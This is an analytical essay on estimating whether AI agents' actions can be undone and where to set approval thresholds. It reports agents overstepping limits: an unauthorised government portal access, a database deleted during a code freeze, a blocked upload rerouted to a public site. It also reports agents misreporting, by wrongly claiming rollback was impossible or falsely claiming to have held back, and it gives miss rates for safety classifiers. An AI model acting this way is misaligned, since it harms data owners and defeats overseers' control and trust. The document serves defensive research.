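In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June. OpenAI had documented the access internally by 12 August, 54 days later, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the access.

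Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

If OpenAI had trained an estimator on its logs in July, this action would probably have counted as uneventful. An action without an incident report may be harmless, or its consequences may not have come to light yet. Suppose incidents come to light at a steady rate, half of them within 60 days. After 30 days, 29 percent have come to light. An estimator trained on month-old actions would treat the other 71 percent of harmful actions as safe.

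A late report can also give the wrong reason for a loss. If an agent had moved a needed file to a Google Drive bin on 19 June, an administrator could still have restored it on 12 August, but not on 10 September. A report that records only the loss would suggest that moving a file to the bin is irreversible, even though the file could have been restored if someone had noticed sooner.

A company can wait several months before it treats an action as uneventful, but by then its systems may have changed. Rhee excluded patients admitted before a 2018 change in medical guidelines, about two thirds of the registry. The Prime Video model uses only the content of each code change because the company replaces its small software services so often that their history becomes outdated.

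An incident from before an office's storage provider introduced soft delete is misleading about whether a deleted bucket can be recovered today. Incidents caused by people may not cover the mistakes that agents make, and those caused by an older agent may involve tools that the new one doesn't have. A gate that blocks actions also changes the records, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.

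### What a report would need to contain

Public databases of AI incidents could help companies that have few incidents of their own. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on press reports, so its information about recovery depends mostly on what journalists found out. Public accounts do describe the recovery in some cases, such as when a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database in 2025.

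Press reports more often describe the scale of the harm. Cyprus Mail's article lists seven earlier data breaches in Australia, with the date, the organisation and the number of people or records affected. It mentions that one company later went into administration, but it doesn't describe any attempt to contain or reverse the damage in any of the seven cases. Leaks are hard to reverse anyway, but a list of deletions in the same format would be no more useful for training an estimator.

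The table shows what a report would need to include, with the deletion of a shared file as an example.

| Information | Example | Why an estimator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior state | File in a shared folder, no separate backup, 12 people with access | To tell apart cases where the same command has different effects |
| Action and permissions | Agent moved the file to the bin with an ordinary user's rights | To know which ways of undoing it were available |
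| Delay before discovery | 40 days | To separate late discovery from immediate loss |
| Each attempted undo | The user searched the bin, then an administrator ran a restore | To know which methods people tried, and who tried them |
| Result | The user found nothing; the administrator recovered the contents but not the sharing settings | To compare what came back with the prior state |
| Time taken | Two days | To apply a time limit |

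This report provides several training examples. After 40 days, the user's attempt to restore failed and the administrator's succeeded. The administrator's restore is a positive example for a one-week limit, but not for a one-day limit. If the state includes access rights, the restore is only a partial success.

Failed attempts to undo an action don't prove on their own that it is irreversible, so an incident report should also explain why people stopped trying. "The provider confirmed that it had erased the last copy" is strong evidence of irreversibility, but "the owner no longer needed the file" is almost none.

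Companies would also have to fill in the same form when a restore succeeds and nobody is harmed, or the file would again contain mostly failures. The extra work could be small where people already investigate incidents. Meta's experts trace what triggered each outage. If they had also recorded how engineers tried to reverse it, the training data would have included an account of the recovery for each of its 1,981 outages.

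## Can a language model's knowledge stand in for experience?

The two-worlds argument applies to any action an agent has never taken, so an office agent that has never deleted a storage bucket can't tell from its own records whether a deleted bucket is recoverable. But some people who have deleted buckets described what happened in outage reports and forum complaints. A language model's training text includes these accounts and provider manuals, so the model can estimate the result of an action that nobody at the company has tried.

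That text describes buckets in general, but whether the company can recover this bucket also depends on facts that aren't in any manual, such as its versioning setting and the function that the agent's tool uses to empty it. The three main ways to use a model's knowledge differ mostly in how they deal with those facts.

### A verdict, a predicted state or an undo plan

The method that takes the least work is for a program to describe the proposed action to the model and ask whether anyone could undo it. The critic that Kang and colleagues compared with POLAR works this way, and must answer with the single word "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE". Under its prompt, compensation counts as an undo, so a refund and an exact restoration get the same answer.

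A gate would work better if its prompt requested a probability and specified the actor, the time limit and what counts as the state. The model will still output a probability when the description lacks the deciding facts. For example, if the description omits a storage bucket's versioning setting, the output is at best an average over many different buckets.

The second method is to ask the model to predict what the files, permissions and copies will look like after the action. A program or a second prompt then looks for a way to restore the original state. For the bucket, the model might predict that every object and every old version will be gone and that anyone will be able to claim the name. Mistakes are easier to spot in such a description than in a one-word verdict, because a reader can see if the model forgot the old versions. The company can also compare predictions with results whenever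 the agent does something harmless. But accurate predictions about renaming files don't prove that predictions about deleting buckets are accurate.

*SIMMER*, a test set in a simulated kitchen, gives some evidence that predicting states helps. A program runs each plan through human-written rules of the kitchen to find failures, including *latent failures*, which don't stop the plan but ruin its result later. *SIMMER* (2026) reports that none of six language models produced error-free plans more than 17 percent of the time. Up to 56 percent of plans contained latent failures, most of them with irreversible consequences. When the models worked through future states explicitly, latent failures fell by up to 72 percent and irreversible ones by up to 75 percent. But a kitchen is an easy case, because heat and water behave the same way in every kitchen, while two storage buckets with the same name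 format can have opposite settings.

The third method is to ask the model for an undo plan and everything that must be true for the plan to work. A program then checks those preconditions with read-only calls, so this is the only one of the three methods that involves checking the actual bucket.

### Checking the plan for the storage bucket

Suppose the agent is about to delete an S3 bucket. The model generates a plan to undo this by removing the markers that simple deletes leave behind, which would make the old versions current again. The plan has at least four preconditions.

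| What must be true | Read-only check |
|---|---|
| Versioning is on | Read the bucket's versioning setting |
| The agent's tool uses simple deletes, not the "empty" function | Read the tool's code |
| The agent has permission to remove the markers | Read the agent's access rights |
| No automatic rule erases old versions before people notice the mistake | Read the bucket's deletion rules |

Before any check, the model puts the probability that the deletion is irreversible at 0.4. It also estimates that the versioning check would report "on" for 95 percent of buckets whose deletion is reversible and for 5 percent of the others. If the check reports "on", Bayes' rule gives

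P(irreversible | on) = (0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.59 ≈ 0.034

If it reports "off", the same calculation gives 0.38 / 0.41, or about 0.93. One call therefore moves the estimate from 40 percent to either 3 or 93 percent without deleting anything.

The 95 and 5 percent figures come from the model's training text, as the prior does, and they can be badly wrong. The "empty" function erases every version even when versioning is on. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the agent's tool uses that function, and that no copy exists elsewhere. If 0.034 is the right figure for simple deletes, the overall probability that the deletion is irreversible is

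0.7 × 0.034 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.32

The versioning check was accurate, but the estimate based on it was almost ten times too low. Reading the tool's code is more useful here than reading the bucket's setting.

A program also must not count the same evidence twice. If the agent reads the versioning setting again and updates with the same figures, the estimate falls from 3.4 to 0.2 percent, although the agent has learned nothing new.

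Some checks that look read-only can make changes. When Waghmare and Sufi reviewed their registry with AI help, the AI suggested the harmless class R0 for a tool that searches a browser page. The suggestion didn't account for an option that makes the tool write its output to a file. A company should therefore decide in advance which calls the program may use for checks, rather than leave the choice to the model.

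Some checks will also fail or return an unclear answer. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent run one limited check and then either continue or hand the task to a person. A requirement of the operation triggers the check, regardless of the model's general confidence. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing such pauses blocked between 87.5 and 91 percent of hazardous actions and left between 75 and 92 percent of the authorised scenarios usable.

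Checks take time, so they are best saved for steps that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed agents in simulated customer service. Each additional wrong turn at a state-changing step reduced the odds of success by up to 92 percent in airline tasks and 96 percent in retail tasks. A 92 percent cut in the odds would lower an 80 percent chance of success to 24 percent. Wrong turns at read-only steps had little or no effect. Cuadron and colleagues then added verification and a targeted reminder before state-changing steps, and removed stale text from the agent's context. Together, these changes raised one model's airline score by 28 percent relative to its starting score.

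### Claude's ratings of real tool calls

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy probably contains the largest published set of model judgments on irreversibility. Claude judged 0.8 percent of actions irreversible, or about 8,000 tool calls. For each call, Claude could use context such as the agent's instructions and the conversation so far.

The researchers compared Claude's classifications with internal data "where possible", and let Claude choose an answer such as "not inferable". Their post describes one result of manual checks, on whether a person was overseeing the agent. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The irreversibility ratings may also be biased, in either direction.

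Claude also couldn't see what happened after a call. Anthropic couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, and believes that many apparent data thefts were tests. For the same reason, Claude could hardly have known whether a deleted database had a backup unless the conversation mentioned one. The ratings reflect how irreversible the actions looked, and nobody checked them by trying to undo the actions.

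Small errors matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. Let r be the true share of irreversible calls, h the share of those that Claude recognises, and f the share of reversible calls that it wrongly flags. Then

0.008 = h × r + f × (1 − r)

The published figure fits more than one value of r, the true share of calls that are irreversible. If Claude never raises a false alarm but recognises only half of the irreversible calls, r is 1.6 percent. If it recognises all of them but wrongly flags one reversible call in 200, r is 0.3 percent.

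The worked example uses the model's 0.4 as a probability, which requires the model to be *calibrated*: about 40 percent of the actions it gives a 40 percent chance of being irreversible should turn out to be so. This is a stronger requirement than getting the overall share right. If the right prior for such buckets were 0.8, the versioning check would leave a 17 percent chance of permanent loss instead of 3.4 percent.

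Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether language models are calibrated about reversibility. Zhang and colleagues compared models with human labels of reversibility, but those labels were too unreliable for a good test. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), three models used as judges matched people's ratings of agents' actions a little over 75 percent of the time on 160 samples, but those ratings concerned hallucinated actions, not reversibility. For now, a company can use a model's probabilities to rank actions for review, but has no good reason to take them literally.

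### Error rates of permission classifiers

Some products already let a model decide which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier built on a language model checks tool calls before they run. Anthropic keeps an internal log of the kind of mistake the classifier is meant to catch, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared Git repository, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database.

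The technology site gu-log (2026) lists error rates from Anthropic's own evaluation of a classifier that works in stages. The table compares the first stage with the whole system.

| Measure | First stage | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

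The later processing cut the false alarms from about 850 to 40, but more than doubled the share of harmful actions that got through, to 17 percent, or about nine out of 52. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In a separate stress test that deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, the miss rate was 81 percent, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

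These rates measure how well the classifier identifies what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete a bucket because she wrongly believes versioning protects the data. She asked for the deletion, so such a classifier could approve it, and the approval would count as correct.

The code editor Cursor has a similar classifier, which comes closer to the third method because it can inspect files before it decides. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the example of a command that runs a Python script. The command doesn't show what the script does, so the classifier can open the file and search the surrounding folders first. Gomes and McPeak tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of their colleagues' work, and made up further cases because the worst actions were too rare in normal use. The classifier blocks about 4 percent of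 the actions it reviews, but they don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

They also ran the same case several times, because the classifier might allow it on six runs and block it on four. In their experience, split verdicts usually meant that the instructions were too vague. A gate could run the same test, collecting several verdicts and sending the action to a person when they differ. Agents' behaviour also varies between runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) covered 2,128 runs by nine models and found no task in which an agent did damage every time. In an exploratory look at frontier models, only one task in 20 still led to damage, but it did so in about half of the runs.

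General knowledge doesn't always beat training on a narrow task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested how well two language models decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. Claude Haiku saw a few examples, while RoBERTa-large, a much older and smaller model, was trained for the job. Haiku withheld a necessary permission in 11 percent of tasks and RoBERTa-large in 21 percent. But when the system had to handle up to 84 percent of tasks automatically, RoBERTa-large could be set to be at least as available as Haiku with less risk from unnecessary permissions.

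### Agents that act first and notice later

A model may know that an action is irreversible and still take it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents recognise when they should hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second task differs in one way, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records, and the agent should refuse it or ask a question.

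An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores 0, and choosing at random scores at most 25 percent. For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent made the critical call, and GPT-5.4 judges its final message. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 percent. The average was 45.7 percent. Agents correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should carry out, but 59.1 percent of those they should leave alone.

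Agents correctly held back in 58.5 percent of tasks that changed something and 61.8 percent of tasks that only asked for a report. If they used what they know about consequences, the first figure should be higher than the second. Liu and colleagues infer that the models' caution doesn't depend on whether a mistake would be irreversible. The data don't quite show this, because some of the changes may have been easy to undo. But an agent that ignores whether a task changes anything is unlikely to be good at judging whether the change can be undone.

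Seven of the models cancelled a customer's flight and only afterwards noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In the categories where the problem emerged during the task, 74 percent of the failures involved an agent that had seen the warning in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. An agent could ignore the result of a versioning check just as easily. A program outside the agent should therefore run the check and stop the deletion if a precondition fails.

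Each agent attempted each task only once, and the newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later models may do better, but progress was uneven. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at carrying out tasks but worse at holding back.

### "Rollback will not work"

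In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit that writes software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, would not work in this case.

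The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he recovered the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July: "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Both reports rely mainly on Lemkin's own posts, but he is a good witness on this point because the data was his and he was angry with Replit at the time.

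The reason for the agent's mistake is unknown. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought it had either made up the answer or didn't know about the available recovery options. Replit's documentation would have helped only partly. According to a passage quoted by The Stack, a rollback also discards database changes, but the passage is about the "development environment", and Lemkin had lost a live database. A model could have read this and still been unsure whether a rollback would help. Instead of giving a verdict, the agent should have listed the saved checkpoints and looked for the database among them, which would have risked nothing.

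The agent's error was a false alarm, which is usually less harmful than missing an irreversible action. Before an action, a false "irreversible" leads to an unnecessary question. After a loss, it can do as much harm as a miss, because an owner who believes it may stop looking for backups and let the last one expire.

The mistaken claim that the deletion could not be undone also appears in public accounts. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although it also reports that Replit's chief executive said the company had backups. The AI Incident Database still lists the case under a title ending in "Loss of Production Data". A model trained on these pages could learn that the deletion was permanent and repeat the mistake to another customer.

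### Documentation that was right when someone wrote it

Other beliefs become false because products change. According to Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier would handle these approvals by default on four of its plans, while business customers would still have to switch it on. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. The handbook has gone through two rounds of corrections since publication.

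A model whose training text ends in the spring of 2026 would predict that a person sees every command before it runs. It might then rate a deletion as low risk, on the assumption that someone would catch the mistake. Its answer would not show that this information is out of date.

Storage rules can change in the same way, for example when a provider shortens how long it keeps deleted buckets. The program can give the model the provider's current documentation instead of relying on the model's memory, and can ask it to name the rule behind each precondition so that a person can look it up. Reading the bucket's live settings is better still, because they show how it is configured today. But some facts, such as what the "empty" function does to old versions, can be learned only from documentation or from a trial on a scratch bucket.

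### When the same model acts and judges

Many systems would use the same model, or two closely related ones, to propose an action and to judge it. The judge would then catch fewer errors than an independent one. Suppose an agent wrongly treats 10 out of 100 irreversible deletions as reversible. A judge that is wrong equally often, but on unrelated cases, would miss about one of those ten, while a judge that makes exactly the same errors would miss all ten and add no protection.

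Anthropic's ratings have this weakness because Claude rated calls made by agents that run on Claude. If Claude deletes something because it wrongly believes a backup exists, it may well rate the deletion as reversible for the same reason.

Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of when agents should stop and ask, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer in 95.3 percent of cases, and their majority answer matched the test owner's label in 97.2 percent. This is a good result on cases that contain the evidence needed to decide. But three models that had learned from the same forum posts could agree just as closely that versioning protects the data in the storage bucket, and all be wrong. The test also doesn't show how well models judge irreversibility, because people wrote its irreversibility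 ratings and it uses them only to weight mistakes in a secondary score.

The agent's own account can also mislead a judge. Liu and colleagues found 115 runs in which the agent took the wrong course and then claimed to have held back. The record of tool calls revealed 98 of these false claims, which a judge reading only the final message would have accepted. The other 17 runs were on tasks with no state-changing call to find, and the judge accepted the agent's claim.

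The judge should get the results of the read-only checks directly from the provider, not from the agent's summary. It may also help to withhold the agent's reasons for thinking the action is safe, since these are the most likely way for a false belief to spread from one model to the other. If the agent explains that versioning protects the bucket, the judge may accept that, whereas a judge that receives the tool's code instead may notice the call that erases every version.

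## How can the estimator be tested, and where should its threshold lie?

To test an estimator, a company needs irreversible actions with known outcomes, which are as scarce for testing as for training. With only 30, the company can't learn much about the miss rate, even if the estimator gets every one right.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose an estimator misses a share p of irreversible actions. If the test cases are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is compatible with a perfect score at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce such a score only 5 percent of the time:

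(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is close to 3/n when n is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this *rule of three* to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. A company needs about 300 irreversible cases without a miss to claim a miss rate below 1 percent.

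Waghmare and Sufi's gate stopped the harmful action in 29 out of 29 attacks. Even if those 29 were a random sample, the gate could still miss up to 9.8 percent of such actions (the 95 percent upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/29) = 0.098). The sample wasn't random, because the attack had reached its goal in 47 runs and Waghmare and Sufi left out the 18 in which they couldn't tell which action was responsible. If the gate would have missed all 18, its miss rate over the 47 runs would be 38 percent.

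Repeated cases add less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Waghmare and Sufi made 64 observations in their Git and database experiments, but these covered only 16 situations, each tried with two texts and repeated once. If an estimator got all 64 right, the formula would give an upper limit on its error rate of 4.6 percent for 64 independent cases and 17 percent for 16. The 17 percent limit is more appropriate because observations of the same situation aren't independent.

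The way a company finds its cases can also hide misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 17 percent miss rate on 52 real cases, in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A dangerous action that nobody noticed couldn't get into the sample. A random sample of all actions would avoid this, but if 1 percent are irreversible, the company would have to check about 30,000 actions to find 300 irreversible ones.

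Developers also shouldn't test the estimator on cases they used to improve it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with one set of examples and, after Anthropic had strengthened it, with a second set that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic reports that the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks in the second set that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the first set.

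An upper limit is useful for judging a claim but can mislead a company choosing between two gates. Suppose gate A missed none of 29 cases and gate B missed 80 of 1,000. The upper limits are 9.8 percent for A and 9.6 percent for B, which slightly favours B. But if every miss rate was equally plausible before the test, A's expected miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2 percent, and its true rate has a 92 percent chance of being below B's observed 8 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits can backfire in later decisions, and recommend using the whole range of plausible values.

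### What rarity does to the alarms

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 1 percent of them are irreversible. The estimator catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Gate asks a person | Gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible calls | 95 | 5 |
| Reversible calls | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 16 percent of the 590 questions concern an irreversible action. In a test set with equal numbers of reversible and irreversible calls, the estimator would be right in 95 percent of its alarms. If only 0.1 percent of calls were irreversible, the same estimator would be right in less than 2 percent of its alarms, so a company can't use the 95 percent figure to predict how many false alarms its staff will see.

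### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an action is irreversible and q the probability that it is a mistake. If an irreversible mistake costs L, allowing the action has an expected cost of p × q × L. Asking a person costs c, mostly in time. The gate should therefore ask when pqL is greater than c, or

p > c / (qL)

With c = 2, q = 0.01 and L = 10,000, the threshold is 2 / 100, or 2 percent. In the earlier storage bucket example, the versioning check left a 3.4 percent probability that the deletion was irreversible, so the agent should still ask.

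The formula treats p as a real probability, so a model trained on a sample with extra failures would need the case-control correction before its scores could be compared with 0.02. The formula also leaves out losses from mistakes that can be undone, and it assumes that q is the same for reversible and irreversible actions.

L is usually the hardest number to estimate. If it is 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.2, and if it is 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.002. Below 200, the threshold is above 1 and the gate should never ask. When L is uncertain, the threshold should be based on its average. Suppose a folder has a 90 percent chance of being worth 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of being worth 1,000,000. The average is 100,900, so the threshold is about 0.002, whereas the most likely value would give 0.2. A small chance of a huge loss therefore determines the threshold. If nobody can put a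 limit on the loss, the gate should ask about everything under this formula. It would be better to estimate L separately for each action, for example from the number of files in the folder and how recently people opened them.

The formula also assumes that the person who is asked always notices the mistake. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

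If people notice a share h of the mistakes, the threshold becomes c / (hqL). It rises from 0.02 to 0.15 when h = 0.136, and to 0.4 when h = 0.05. In the example of 10,000 calls, the 590 questions cost 1,180. They would prevent an expected loss of 9,500 if people noticed every mistake, but only about 1,290 if they noticed 13.6 percent. Lowering the threshold can also end up preventing fewer mistakes, because each extra question makes people less attentive to the next.

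Anthropic used this study to promote its classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own data. But users approve 97 percent of permission requests in Claude Code, which suggests that many of them don't read the requests closely.

A gate doesn't always need a person. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a false alarm leads only to one retry, c is much smaller and the company can set a lower threshold.

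### The outcomes that a gate hides

After a company switches on a gate, its records no longer show how the blocked actions would have turned out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes don't represent all defendants.

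The problem is worse for reversibility. A court finds out whether a released defendant returns, but when a gate allows a deletion, the company learns whether it was reversible only if somebody tries to undo it.

A common correction gives more weight to approved actions of a kind that people rarely approve. If people approve one in ten deletions of a certain kind, each approved deletion counts ten times. This assumes that every kind of action has some chance of approval. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this assumption is rarely reasonable, since experts always decide the clearest cases in the same way. If nobody ever approves the deletion of an unversioned bucket, there are no outcomes of such deletions to reweight.

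The resulting error can be large. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), the reweighted estimate is off by exactly the expected reward of the actions that the old policy never took. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's actions are of a kind that the old gate always blocked but a new gate would allow, at an average loss of 500. The estimate of the new gate's losses would then be too low by 5 per action, however long the log is.

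Reweighting also fails if people base decisions on information that isn't in the log. For example, an administrator may approve a deletion because she remembers a copy on an old server. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers in such cases. An exact answer requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for the decisions and that every kind of case has a real chance of being observed.

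De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes with the experts' judgement wherever the experts are consistent. They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where staff learn the outcome only if they investigate. In a version with partly simulated outcomes, a model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on calls that staff had confidently and correctly dismissed, but this showed only when they added those calls to the test set.

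In an office, this method would label an action irreversible if people consistently refused it. That is a cautious guess, but people also refuse actions simply because they don't want them. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave the case where people share a misconception to future work.

If the company retrains its estimator on the new records, the gaps can persist. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a model whose predictions determine which outcomes its developers see. An estimator that wrongly scores a harmless action as irreversible may never get the evidence that would correct it. The usual remedy is to let through a random share of the blocked cases, but here that would mean deliberately destroying data. The company can instead run those actions on scratch copies, if it assumes that real objects behave the same way.

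### Replaying old runs

In a replay, a program feeds recorded actions to the gate and counts where it would have intervened. This risks nothing, and a company can try 20 thresholds on the same runs in an afternoon. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, their gate would have produced 1,904 questions in the runs without an attack. It would have interrupted all but 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded. A narrower rule that stopped only the most severe calls would have produced 1,087 questions in the runs without an attack, but it would have stopped only 9 of the 29 attacks.

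A replay assumes that the recorded actions resemble future ones, which is doubtful here because all the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A replay also can't show how an agent would react to being stopped. This one counted later calls in each run as if no earlier call had been stopped. In a case at Anthropic, an agent's upload to an internal drive failed, so it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. If an agent responded to a gate's refusal in a similar way, the replay would count the refusal as a success.

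### Running the gate silently

A company can also run the estimator alongside its human approvers without letting it affect anything. People make every decision, and a program records what the gate would have done. This tests the estimator on current actions, with the agent reacting to real decisions.

The results depend on the cases where people and the gate disagree. When a person approves an action that the gate would have stopped, the company can try to undo it and see which was right. It can't do this when a person refuses an action that the gate would have allowed, because the action is never taken. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes this problem at a small-loans company, which had no repayment records for applicants its loan officers had turned down. For such refusals, a company can only calculate a best and a worst case.

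Suppose people refuse 300 of 10,000 actions, and the gate would have allowed 200 of those. Among the actions that both would allow, later attempts to undo them reveal five that are irreversible. The gate would let through between 5 and 205 irreversible actions, depending on how many of the 200 disputed actions are irreversible. That range is too wide to be useful, because people refuse 3 percent of actions while only 1 percent are irreversible in this example. The company could narrow it by testing the 200 disputed actions on scratch objects.

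Differences in strictness between approvers allow another test. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the cases that the most lenient approver allowed. They have the estimator block the cases it rates riskiest until it is as strict as another approver, then compare the remaining failures with that approver's. This requires cases to reach approvers more or less at random, and it can't test the estimator on actions that even the most lenient approver would refuse.

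A randomised trial is more exact, but it measures only whether the estimator's score helps people decide, not how well the gate would do without them. Half of the approvers see the score and half don't. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of irreversible actions. If the first group allows three irreversible actions per 1,000 and the second allows five, the score led people to stop two more per 1,000. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues use this reasoning to compare the two groups without knowing how any refused case would have turned out.

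The company can fill part of the gap by planting requests, as in Anthropic's study with paid testers. It knows the right answer and never runs the command, so it can count misses directly. But a planted command may be easier to recognise than a real mistake. And if the company wrongly believes that versioning protects a bucket, it won't plant that case as an irreversible one.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

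*Conformal risk control* chooses the threshold from a set of test cases so that the expected error stays below a target, α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove this without any assumption about how good the underlying model is. For a reversibility gate, the company collects n irreversible cases and scores them. It then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

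(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The proof treats the next irreversible action as one more case. If all n + 1 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely, the next one is no more likely to be a miss than any other. Its score is still unknown, so the formula conservatively counts it as a miss. With 299 cases and a target of 1 percent, the threshold may miss two of them, since (2 + 1)/300 = 0.01. With 99 cases it may miss none, and with fewer than 99 the target can be met only if the gate stops every action.

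This seems to need far fewer cases than the rule of three, but its guarantee is weaker. The 1 percent is an average over all the sets of cases the company might have collected. A particular threshold with no misses in 99 cases could still plausibly have a miss rate of 3 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show the difference in a test on images of gut polyps, where the target was to miss at most 10 percent of the affected area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87 percent with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so individual splits often exceeded the target.

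The choice of which error to limit matters as much as the target. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate mobile apps, and limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out, with 1 percent as an example target. If 0.8 percent of an agent's actions are harmful, a gate that allows everything meets that target. A company that wants to limit the share of irreversible actions its gate misses has to calibrate on irreversible actions alone.

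Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that when a method certifies whole tool calls against a single target, many harmless inputs can mask failures in a rare dangerous one, such as the recipient of a payment. They set a separate threshold for each type of input and pool the rarest types. An office could likewise set separate thresholds for emails and bucket deletions, but each group would then need its own 99 cases to support a 1 percent target.

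Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If the company calibrates on scratch buckets, or the provider later shortens its retention period, the guarantee does not cover the agent's real work. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) checks for such drift after each tool call and can hand the task to a person if the check raises an alarm.

The standard proof also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the error. This is true for a single action, but stopping one action can change what the agent tries next. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the requirement can fail when the threshold affects the agent's behaviour, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the error can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such cases, but a company would still need data on how its agent reacts to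 being stopped.

### Combining evidence that shares its mistakes

A company may have several weak signals about the same action, such as the order of events in its logs, an engineer's label and a language model's estimate. If these signals share a source of error, treating them as independent makes the estimator overconfident. Suppose the odds of reversibility start even, and each of three signals indicates "reversible" for 90 percent of reversible actions and 20 percent of irreversible ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If all three indicate "reversible" and their errors are independent, the odds rise to 4.5³, or about 91 to 1, and the probability of irreversibility is 1.1 percent. If all three rely on the same forum post, they count as one signal, and the probability is 18 percent. With a threshold of 0.02, the gate would allow the action in the first case and require approval in the second.

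The way to measure this overlap is to run every signal on the same cases with known outcomes and count the misses they share. Anthropic's study allows such a count for people and the classifier:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

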